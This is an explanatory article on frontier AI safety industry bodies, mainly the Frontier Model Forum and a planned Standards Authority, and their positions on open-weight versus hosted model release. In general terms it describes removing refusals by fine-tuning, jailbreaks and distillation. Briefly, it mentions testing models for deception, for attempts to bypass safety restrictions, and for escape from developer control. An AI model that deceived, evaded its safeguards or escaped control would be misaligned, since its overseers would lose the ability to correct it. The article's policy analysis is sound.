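# Industry bodies for frontier AI safety and their positions on open and closed model release

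## Model weights, ways of releasing them, and kinds of industry body

Industry bodies for frontier AI safety are organisations through which the companies that build the most capable AI models work together on the dangers those models pose. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, though each body and law defines the threshold slightly differently. The best known body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The AI Alliance and the newer Open Secure AI Alliance bring together companies and institutions that favour openly available models and tools. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI was still in preparation in late September 2026.

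Many of the differences between these groups concern who gets a finished model's weights, a decision every developer has to make.

### What the holder of the weights can do

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They start out roughly random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Nearly all of the model's abilities are stored in those numbers. According to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a newsletter explainer from mid-2026, a model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of weights, in a file that can be several hundred gigabytes. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement.

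Most people use a closed model, whose weights stay with the developer or its hosts. Users send text to the host's servers and get an answer back, either through a product such as a chatbot or through a programming interface (an API), which lets other software send the requests. The developer can monitor this traffic, decide what the model refuses, and quickly replace the model.

Someone who holds the weights can run the model in private. A hospital, for example, can keep patient records and staff queries inside its own network. The holder can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. According to the same explainer, this takes hours on a single high-end graphics chip with methods that adjust only a small share of the weights. Some developers also sell fine-tuning of closed models, but it happens on their machines and under their rules.

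Fine-tuning is also one way to remove a model's restrictions, because a model refuses dangerous requests only as a result of its developer's training, and more training can undo that. The filters that screen questions and answers are usually separate software, so a holder can leave them out. Finally, the holder can keep using the model after its developer retires it. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its interface in mid-2026, every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working, whereas a company running a downloaded model would have been unaffected.

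Someone who has a model's weights but not its training data and code can't check what the model learned from, look for copyrighted material in that data, or reproduce the model from scratch. Users of a closed model can copy some of its abilities without seeing its weights by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list of five properties that distinguish downloadable models: broader access, easier customisation, local running and adaptation, no way to revoke access, and no way to monitor use. People who want open weights cite the earlier items, while people who fear them cite the later ones. But a developer can't choose among the five, because they all result from the file being on somebody else's computer.

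### The range of release

Between keeping a model inside the company and publishing everything lie several intermediate options. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, has an adapted list of seven:

- fully closed, where nobody outside can use the model (Google's Flamingo);
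- hosted access through one application (Midjourney's image generator);
- access through an API (Anthropic's Claude 4);
- an API that also allows fine-tuning (OpenAI's GPT-5);
- open weights, which anyone can download (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1);
- weights, data and code together, with limits on use (BLOOM, from the research collective BigScience);
- all of these with no limits on use.

Developers may still use a model at the closed end internally. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), they already use AI systems inside the company to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work.

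Solaiman counts staged release as a separate level, though it is really a schedule in which the developer gives access to widening groups, with checks between steps. In 2019, OpenAI released four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, over nine months while it and outside partners studied the possible harms. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version first and planning to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Weights can also leak when downloads are limited to approved researchers, since researchers share files with each other, although Solaiman still thinks the barrier is worth something. If a check goes badly, a developer can reverse most steps toward openness, but not the publication of weights.

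Some companies release both open and closed models, so companies can't be neatly sorted into open and closed ones. OpenAI sells access to GPT-5 and has also published the weights of two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Google keeps its Gemini models closed but gives away Gemma 4 under a permissive licence. Meta, long the company most associated with open weights, released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

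### Two definitions of open-source AI

People often call any downloadable model "open source". In software, the settled meaning of the term is that anyone may use, study, change and share the program, and gets the source code needed to do so. A trained model has no source code in quite that sense, because nobody wrote its weights, so the software definition doesn't settle what a developer must publish for a model to count as open source.

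In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a strict definition of open-source AI. Version 1.0 keeps the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. To make these freedoms usable in practice, it requires developers to provide the model's parameters, meaning the weights and other settings; the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it; and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

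That last requirement does not oblige developers to release all their training data. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Initiative says developers must share whatever data they legally can and describe the rest in detail, so that open-source AI can exist in fields such as medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing records. Some critics want the release of all training data to be mandatory. The Initiative replies that this would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

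The AI Alliance asks for much less in its working definition, which covers the weights, the code needed to run the model, a permissive licence and some documentation. Training code and data are welcome but optional. The Alliance argues that a single fixed definition could discourage developers from publishing anything, and that if regulators wrote a narrow one into law, a few large companies might own all the most advanced AI.

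The difference is clearest with Llama. Volunteers who tested the Initiative's definition found that Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed it, while OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia from EleutherAI passed. The Alliance names the Llama family first among its examples of open-source models. This choice is slightly awkward even by the Alliance's own standard, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes Llama's licence conditions as restrictive.

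Policymakers are debating whether to exempt open models from some rules, such as reporting duties, and whoever controls the definition of "open" has a large say in who gets any exemption. The definition matters little, though, to the question of danger.

Anyone with a model's weights can run it, retrain it and remove its refusals, so a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are released, whether or not it passes the Initiative's test. The strict definition also rules out one precaution, a licence that forbids harmful uses, because it requires freedom to use the system "for any purpose". "Open-weight" is the more useful term here because it covers any model whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer publishes.

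### A flaw found a week after launch

Suppose a developer launches a new model, and a week later an outside researcher finds that an odd way of phrasing a request gets it to write working code for breaking into hospital computers.

If the model is hosted, the developer can start responding the same day. It can search its records for the phrasing to learn whether anyone used it before the researcher did. It can also add a filter on its servers that blocks such requests, and suspend the accounts of people who have exploited the flaw. Over the following weeks, it can retrain the model and move every user to the corrected version, whether they want it or not. If none of this works, it can withdraw the model.

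These measures have limits. An attacker keeps any code the model has already written, and filters often miss a reworded request. A developer can switch off a hosted model worldwide in one step, but paying customers who have done nothing wrong lose it too. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone after US export controls obliged it to cut off foreign nationals, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reported that the suspension began on 12 June and that Fable 5 came back from 1 July with changed safeguards.

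Now suppose the weights have been public for that week. The developer has no record of what people asked their own copies and no accounts to suspend. It can publish a warning and corrected weights, but it can't make anyone install the new weights. It can ask Hugging Face and GitHub, the main sites that host such files, to take the flawed version down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but determined ones can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Cloud companies that offer the model to their own customers can add filters. Versions that other people modified during the week probably have the flaw too, and how to trace them is still a research problem.

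How well open weights work when a model has a flaw depends a lot on who the flaw hurts. They work fairly well if the model gives wrong drug doses, because the hospitals running it would want the fix, and those with the skill could retrain their copies without waiting for the developer. More outsiders could also study the fault, since they would have the whole model. But a patch would not stop someone from using the model to write the hospital break-in code, because that person would not install it.

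For an open-weight model, most of the safety work has to come before release. Pre-release testing, by the developer or outsiders, has to cover both the model as published and what a hostile user could turn it into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, then checked whether it reached a dangerous level of ability in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI also compared the model with existing open-weight models to see whether the release would advance what such models could do in biology. This comparison concerns marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools.

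### Five kinds of arrangement

The organisations that take positions on all this differ a good deal in what they can ask of a member.

A safety forum, such as the Frontier Model Forum, lets competitors exchange information about dangers and write guidance together. A standards body goes further and sets requirements that a company can be tested against. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is a standards body, and its founders have modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry pays for it, it sets and enforces rules for that industry, and the government supervises it. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are going ahead with the AI body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and hope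 to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

An advocacy coalition tries to persuade the public and lawmakers, while a technical project produces software and specifications that anyone can adopt. The Coalition for Secure AI is almost purely a technical project and works under OASIS, a non-profit that oversees open-source software projects. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) lists both OpenAI and Anthropic among its founders. Other groups do both kinds of work. The AI Alliance campaigns for openness and also funds and runs projects. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker NVIDIA launched with other companies in July 2026, builds security tools, and one of its members argued for open models in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

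Companies can make pledges to a government without forming an organisation. These voluntary commitments are public promises that no statute requires. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it will apply stronger safeguards, and says what the company will do when a model reaches one. The European Union's code of practice is a borderline case because signing it is voluntary, but it helps companies meet duties that are legally binding.

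| Date | Name | Kind | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Partnership on AI | Forum, broader than safety | Companies and non-profits develop good practice for AI in general |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Pledge to a government | Leading US developers promise safety testing before release, among other things |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Safety forum | Four frontier developers set up a body for shared safety work |
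| December 2023 | AI Alliance | Advocacy coalition with technical projects | Companies and research institutions promote open AI development |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Pledge to governments | Developers promise to publish safety frameworks |
| July 2024 | Coalition for Secure AI | Technical project | Companies develop shared methods for securing AI applications |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary code backed by a law | Signatories follow set practices to meet duties under the EU AI Act |
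| July 2026 | Open Secure AI Alliance | Technical project with advocacy | NVIDIA and others build and share open security tools |
| September 2026 | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Standards body, planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic prepare a launch for late 2026 or early 2027 |

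## The Frontier Model Forum: members, work and stance on release

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. The Brussels Times' *US AI giants form self-regulatory watchdog* reported that the European Union was still finalising its AI law and tensions in the US Congress were blocking any American one, so the White House was pressing companies to make their own products safe. A week before the launch, seven companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024, and the Forum now consists of all of those seven companies except Inflection, a start-up.

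The Forum's founders agreed to share knowledge about AI safety risks with each other, policymakers and academics. Calling the Forum a "watchdog" overstated its role, because it had no power over its founders.

The Forum's membership has not changed since Meta and Amazon joined. Its executive director, Meserole, named the same six companies in his June 2026 testimony to a US House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). The Forum's *Publications* page, which also lists its news, has no announcement of a new member up to its latest entry, dated 31 July 2026.

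### Who can join

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three conditions for joining. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a track record of safety, which means publishing guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks, supporting outside research, and running safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's deployment. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

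The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model launched in October 2026 would only have to beat those already in wide use in October 2025, so a developer about a year behind the leaders could still join. The Forum says it chose this definition deliberately, to include more companies that could contribute.

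The other conditions do more to limit membership to large developers. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and fewer can also staff safety reviews throughout its life and pay dues for three years. A university laboratory or an independent testing company can't become a member without a frontier model, however much it knows about safety.

None of the membership conditions concerns how a member releases its models, and Meta joined while it was the best-known publisher of open weights. However, the wording fits hosted models better, because a developer can delay an open release after a bad safety review but can't suspend one that has already happened.

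### Governance and money

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations. Its board has six people, one from each member. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists their jobs, most of which are in policy. For example, OpenAI's representative is its head of national security policy, and Microsoft's is its chief responsible AI officer.

In the launch announcement, *Our purpose*, the Forum's founders also promised outsiders a formal role, on an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds. The Forum's website still described a future "global advisory board" in 2024, but the Forum's 2026 account of its governance mentions only the executive director and the members' board. Outside experts have some influence over the technical content, because they attend working groups and review drafts, but they have no vote on what the Forum does.

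Members' fees pay for this work. The Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members paid equal shares, each contributed about $500,000 in the second year. Programmes accounted for between 55% and 61% of spending over the two years, and administration for most of the rest. The annual report gives no staff numbers, but a budget of that size can only support a small office. Much of the expertise comes from the members' employees.

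### The workstreams

The annual report lists technical workstreams on biology, cyber threats, security and safety frameworks. By 2026, the Forum's website also listed one on nuclear risks.

In the biology group, specialists from inside and outside the companies work out how someone might misuse a model and how to test for it. The group also has to decide how much to publish, since an attacker could learn from a detailed test result which model to use and what to ask. In March 2025 it proposed sorting results into three tiers: those for the public, those for trusted experts only, and those the developer keeps to itself. Two months later the Forum described an emerging agreement among companies on a core capability threshold for biology.

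The Frontier Model Forum's cyber group studies how AI models could attack computer systems and how defenders can use the models. The Forum says on its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page that experts review everything the group writes before publication because the material could help attackers. The security group works on protecting AI systems, including the places where companies train and run them. The Forum's *AI Security Workstream* page lists guidance on basic security practices and a brief on distillation. The nuclear group is newer and has published less, with one research update in January 2026.

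The group on safety frameworks has produced the most detailed work, a series of five technical reports on how to put a framework into practice. Usually, a developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum is not solely responsible for this, because its members had also promised governments in 2024 that they would publish frameworks.

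The series does not settle which baseline a developer should use to judge how much danger a new model adds, and the choice matters a good deal for open weights. In a report on risk thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum compares a fixed baseline with one that moves as other models come out. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on. A moving baseline avoids that problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each risky release makes the next one look less risky by comparison and the total danger climbs. Open weights make the creep harder to reverse. A host can withdraw a dangerous model and bring the baseline back down, but a model whose weights have been published stays available.

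### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also pays for research by others. Its four founders and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over the fund.

The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The second, in November 2025, gave just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients and added cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The two rounds total about $9.2 million. The Forum says it has allocated more than $10 million overall and that the remainder will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

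The best example of work funded by this money is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio. Its 322 questions combine text with images such as micrographs to test whether a model can help someone troubleshoot practical virus research. Textbook knowledge is a poor guide to this ability because laboratory work often fails for reasons that textbooks leave out. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the questions, so a developer planning an open release could run the same test as one planning a hosted product.

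Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. When the annual report came out, the prompts were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

### How competitors share warnings

In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page gives three categories of what they can exchange:

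- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request that gets past a model's refusals) or a method of corrupting training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and the people behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own in dangerous ways.

If staff at one Frontier Model Forum company find a jailbreak that works on their own model, they can pass it to the other five, who try it on theirs and adjust their filters if it works. A recipient can also use it to design new tests or to generate training examples that teach its model to refuse. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which the Forum published in May 2026, lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all for safety or security, so a company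 can't use a competitor's warning to build a better coding assistant.

These limits exist partly because antitrust law restricts what competitors can tell each other, and because companies want to protect their trade secrets. The Forum had to make legal and technical arrangements to address both concerns before members could speak candidly. The Forum also says it keeps the scope narrow because people who receive a lot of vague warnings soon stop reading them.

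So far only the six members take part, though the Forum wants to bring in other frontier developers and is looking at what it could appropriately share with governments. For now, a developer outside the Forum gets no warning through this channel, even if its model has the same flaw. A warning is also less useful for an open-weight model, because its developer can't patch the copies already in use.

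The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but its brief doesn't describe any of them, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust. In its earlier *Progress Update*, from February 2026, the Forum says the exchange is meant to cover biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks to the public, a considerably broader purpose than protecting the members' own products.

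The best-known proposed use of the Forum is closer to self-protection. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet had announced a plan on 6 April to share information through the Forum about Chinese-linked efforts to steal their proprietary information. They would also report on those efforts publicly. The plan was very likely aimed in large part at distillation. Six weeks earlier, the Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* had warned that a copied model may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards.

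It is less clear whether the plan has gone into effect. Meserole did not mention the plan in the section of his June testimony on distillation. He asked the government to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. This suggests the members still saw legal obstacles two months after the announcement.

Even if companies share information successfully, that might not achieve much alone. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that industry defences are necessary but insufficient. Copying a model at scale still takes a lot of computing power, so export controls can limit it in a way that information sharing can't.

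### What the Forum has said about open weights

The Forum appears never to have taken a position on whether developers should publish model weights. By the end of July 2026 it had issued 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, and none has "open weights" or "open source" in its title.

The Frontier Model Forum had a good opportunity to state its position on open models in early 2025, when the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. *Request for Information for a new US AI Action Plan (OSTP RFI)*, a summary of the consultation posted on the online forum LessWrong, lists "model development and open source" among the topics. The AI Alliance replied that open-source AI was good for the American economy and that the government should prioritize using it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) recommended more money for the science of testing, international standards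 and national security evaluations, but did not address open models.

The Forum came closer to addressing open release in September 2024, when the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft guidance about misuse. In its *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024), the Forum supported judging the most serious dangers by marginal risk and asked NIST to keep its guidance consistent with another agency's report on open weights. It quoted that report's definition of marginal risk, but only to illustrate the method. Supporters and opponents of open weights can both accept this test and still disagree about how large the marginal risk is.

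The Forum comes closest to a stance on open release in Meserole's 2026 testimony. He warned that "when adversarially distilled models are openly released, malicious actors of all kinds" can use the models' abilities without safeguards.

This objection is limited to open releases of models that someone has copied from a competitor against its terms. The reasoning seems to apply more widely, because a user can strip the safeguards from any capable open-weight model, including one that a company trained itself, but Meserole did not draw that conclusion. The Forum's brief on distillation even classes training on the outputs of a permissively licensed open-source model as authorised.

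### Possible reasons for the silence

Disagreement among the members is the most obvious explanation. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led a coalition that published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", on 24 July 2026. AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* contrasted the models the letter defends with the closed frontier products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic hold four of the six seats on the Forum's board, so the board would find it hard to agree on a statement for or against open weights.

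The timing fits this explanation less well. The Forum's four founders were its only members for the first ten months, and it took no position then either. But it published very little in that period (a brief on red-teaming and another on measuring training compute), so its early silence is weak evidence either way.

A second possible reason is the Forum's technical mandate, which is to identify good practice and advance the science. This could explain why it doesn't campaign, but not its lack of technical advice. How to test whether a model's safeguards withstand hostile fine-tuning is an engineering question, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2025) shows that much work remains to be done on it. The Forum could publish a test method without saying whether anyone should release an open-weight model.

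The policy against lobbying is an even weaker reason. US law allows business associations to lobby, so the Forum chose this restriction itself. Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policy measures, so that the Forum would remain a credible source of information. Yet the Forum has urged the government to fund testing and to build on existing channels for sharing information before creating new ones. A policy that permits this surely also permits a technical brief on what a careful open release involves.

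Disagreement therefore looks like the main cause, and the other two may be convenient reasons to avoid the matter. This is an inference from how members behave elsewhere, and a small staff with many other subjects to cover could also explain the record.

This gap matters because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds in its review of practice across developers and countries, there is no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. The Forum seems as well placed as any body to draft one, since it has members with experience of both open and closed release, a working group on safety frameworks and a private channel for sensitive findings.

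### Which safeguards survive publication

The Forum's technical work contains much of what such a standard would need. *Frontier Mitigations*, a Forum technical report from June 2025, describes the safeguards that members use or are researching, along with their known weaknesses. It devotes only a few lines to open weights, mainly to note that providers of open-weight models may follow different practices. But its descriptions of the safeguards are detailed enough to work out what would happen to each one if the developer published the model's weights.

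| Safeguard | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of training data | Reduces some dangerous abilities | Stays in effect until someone supplies the missing knowledge |
| "Unlearning" specific knowledge after training | Still experimental | Holders may reverse it with a small set of data |
| Training the model to refuse | Stops many requests, though jailbreaks get through | Holders can undo it, sometimes with dozens of examples |
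| Filters and human review of questions and answers | The host can block requests and close accounts | Works only where the holder chooses to run it |
| Identity checks and levels of access | The host decides who can use which abilities | No longer restricts anyone who can download the file |
| Staged deployment | Each step informs the next | Useful before publication only |
| Limits on the tools and systems a model can reach | The host sets them | The holder sets them |
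| Support for outside defences, such as screening orders for DNA | Works | Works equally well |

Filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard built into an open-weight model. If the training data omits the details of how to enhance a pathogen, nobody can recover them just by removing the model's refusals. An attacker would have to find the material and train the model on it, or paste it into the conversation.

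The Forum points out two difficulties with filtering. Much of the same biology is useful for making vaccines, so thorough filtering would make the model worse at legitimate science. A model can also combine harmless-looking facts into a dangerous ability, so a developer can't be sure the filter has worked without testing the model.

Refusal training is weak for a different reason, which is that it changes a model's behavior but not its underlying abilities, so very few examples can reverse it. It is still useful after publication, because most people who download a model will never retrain it, and a hospital or school has good reason to keep the refusals. Such users can also add filters such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, published models that check questions and answers for harmful content. These safeguards would not stop a capable attacker, who would remove the refusals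 and run the model without filters.

Defences outside the model don't depend on anyone's cooperation with the developer. A company that makes DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences regardless of which model helped the customer design them. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and finding flaws in the software that runs power stations also don't depend on which model was used. A developer can contribute to these defences, but others have to run them.

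The Forum says that developers currently rely more on safeguards they apply after deployment than on methods for limiting a model's abilities, because they can implement and assess the safeguards more reliably. Many of these safeguards are filters, monitoring and access controls, which a developer gives up by publishing the model's weights. A developer releasing a very capable model openly would therefore have to base its safety case mostly on the methods that the Forum's members trust less.

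One piece of the Forum's testing advice applies well to open-weight models. Many developers give outside testers at least as much access as an attacker would have, sometimes including the weights. This is a deliberately pessimistic assumption for a hosted model, but anyone attacking an open-weight model already has the weights.

### Guidance without enforcement

Members don't have to follow any of this advice. The Forum's published criteria and account of its governance describe no audits, fines or procedure for expelling a company that ignores its own safety framework. *Frontier Mitigations* mostly lists things developers "may" do, and the Forum adds that other approaches are equally valid. A member could still release a model, open or closed, that its own tests had shown to be dangerous.

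The Forum can answer that acting as an enforcer would make it worse at its present job. In its May 2026 brief, it argues that information sharing depends on trust, and that companies will hold back if they expect a warning to bring a regulatory penalty. A company that finds an embarrassing flaw needs to be able to tell its competitors quickly. The Forum can also point to its part in developing formal standards. In his testimony, Meserole cites a project at INCITS, an American standards committee for information technology, to write a standard for managing the risks particular to frontier AI. A customer or regulator could hold a company to a finished standard more easily than to a brief that lists options.

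This is a good reason to keep the warning channel free of penalties, but a much weaker reason to have nobody check whether members do what their frameworks promise. The Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, which can be compulsory and goes to an authority, and it thinks the two can coexist. Sharing and inspection could also coexist if different organisations did them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have reached a similar view, since the Standards Authority they are planning would test companies against set requirements, a role the Forum does not have.

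## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the authority on 14 July 2026 in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for a US standards body that would test the most capable models before release. He expects AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain within a few years, and he thinks companies and countries are racing so hard that they can't understand what they are building.

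Peers's *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, among those who praised the idea. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described the Trump administration's response as very positive and said he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

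### What FINRA does

Hassabis modeled the planned authority on FINRA, the US brokerage regulator. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors daily trading for manipulation, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

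Most of FINRA's power comes from US securities law. A US brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels can't carry on that business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

FINRA differs from an AI standards body in other ways too. It oversees roughly 3,000 firms, so it can risk offending any one of them, whereas there are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers. Its examiners also check brokers against rules the industry has understood for decades, while tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are new. Hassabis expects to revise these tests about every three months at first.

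### How the review would work

The standards body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold score. A model that reached the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their internal systems, vet key staff and fund enough safety research.

Developers would initially submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test for national security risks, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Other tests would check for signs of deception and for attempts by the model to bypass its safety restrictions.

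At first, developers would help write these tests, so they could train a model to do well on them. Hassabis therefore wants the body to build up its own staff and write tests that developers never see. Once the procedure proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. In an emergency, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

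Hassabis says the framework could apply to frontier models from any country, "whether they are open or closed". Models below the threshold, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He also wants open-source representatives on the board, alongside independent technical experts, but doesn't say how many or who would choose them. Choosing them could be contentious because the Open Source Initiative and the AI Alliance disagree about which models are open source.

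### How much power the government would hold

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all wanted the United States to set the terms and wanted the rules to cover only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. They differed on how much power the government should have.

Of the three proposals, Amodei's would create the most powerful body, a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day. Axios likened it to the Federal Aviation Administration, and SiliconANGLE noted that Amodei published his proposal about a month before Hassabis. Hassabis would start with voluntary review by an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Altman's version could work without any government power. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), from a Hong Kong news service, reported in September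 that Altman would welcome a federal framework but thought the leading laboratories had to set up a standards body even without government support.

The bill that Anthropic later drafted gives the government less power than the aviation comparison suggests. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Department of Commerce could act to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

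The FAA doesn't let an airliner carry passengers until the manufacturer has shown that the design is safe. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could release a model unless the government persuaded a judge that it was dangerous. The later, mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan is stricter, because the developer would have to pass the tests before release. Testing before release matters more for open weights, because a judge's order after release wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

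### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei returned to the subject on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that the industry should slow down and gave a three-part plan. Anthropic committed to the first part on its own. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. The news agency ANI described the other two parts as coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally, and reported that Altman had pledged to match the commitment on evaluators.

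Evaluators who work inside the company can see a lot that examiners given only the finished model can't. They could notice an alarming test result halfway through training, or study a model that the company uses internally and never releases. If the company planned to publish weights, they could check how it had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering is among the few safeguards that still work on a downloaded copy, and it is hard to judge from the finished model alone.

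A company that invites evaluators in can presumably ask them to leave, unless a contract or law prevents it. Amodei's promise gives evaluators access but not a veto over releases. Hassabis replied that the essay pointed in the right direction and linked to his own proposal. The two ideas fit together fairly well, since a standards body could decide who was qualified to be an embedded evaluator and what they should report.

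### From a White House plan to a private one

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been holding working-group meetings on a standards body since July. At first they wanted one with federal oversight, and the White House got as far as drafting an executive order for a public-private regulator.

The order then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang. Both explanations could be true, as officials may have lost enthusiasm after the two executives objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved.

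OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information revealed the private plan and its provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

SAFA would have four main jobs:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment;
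- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turning the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

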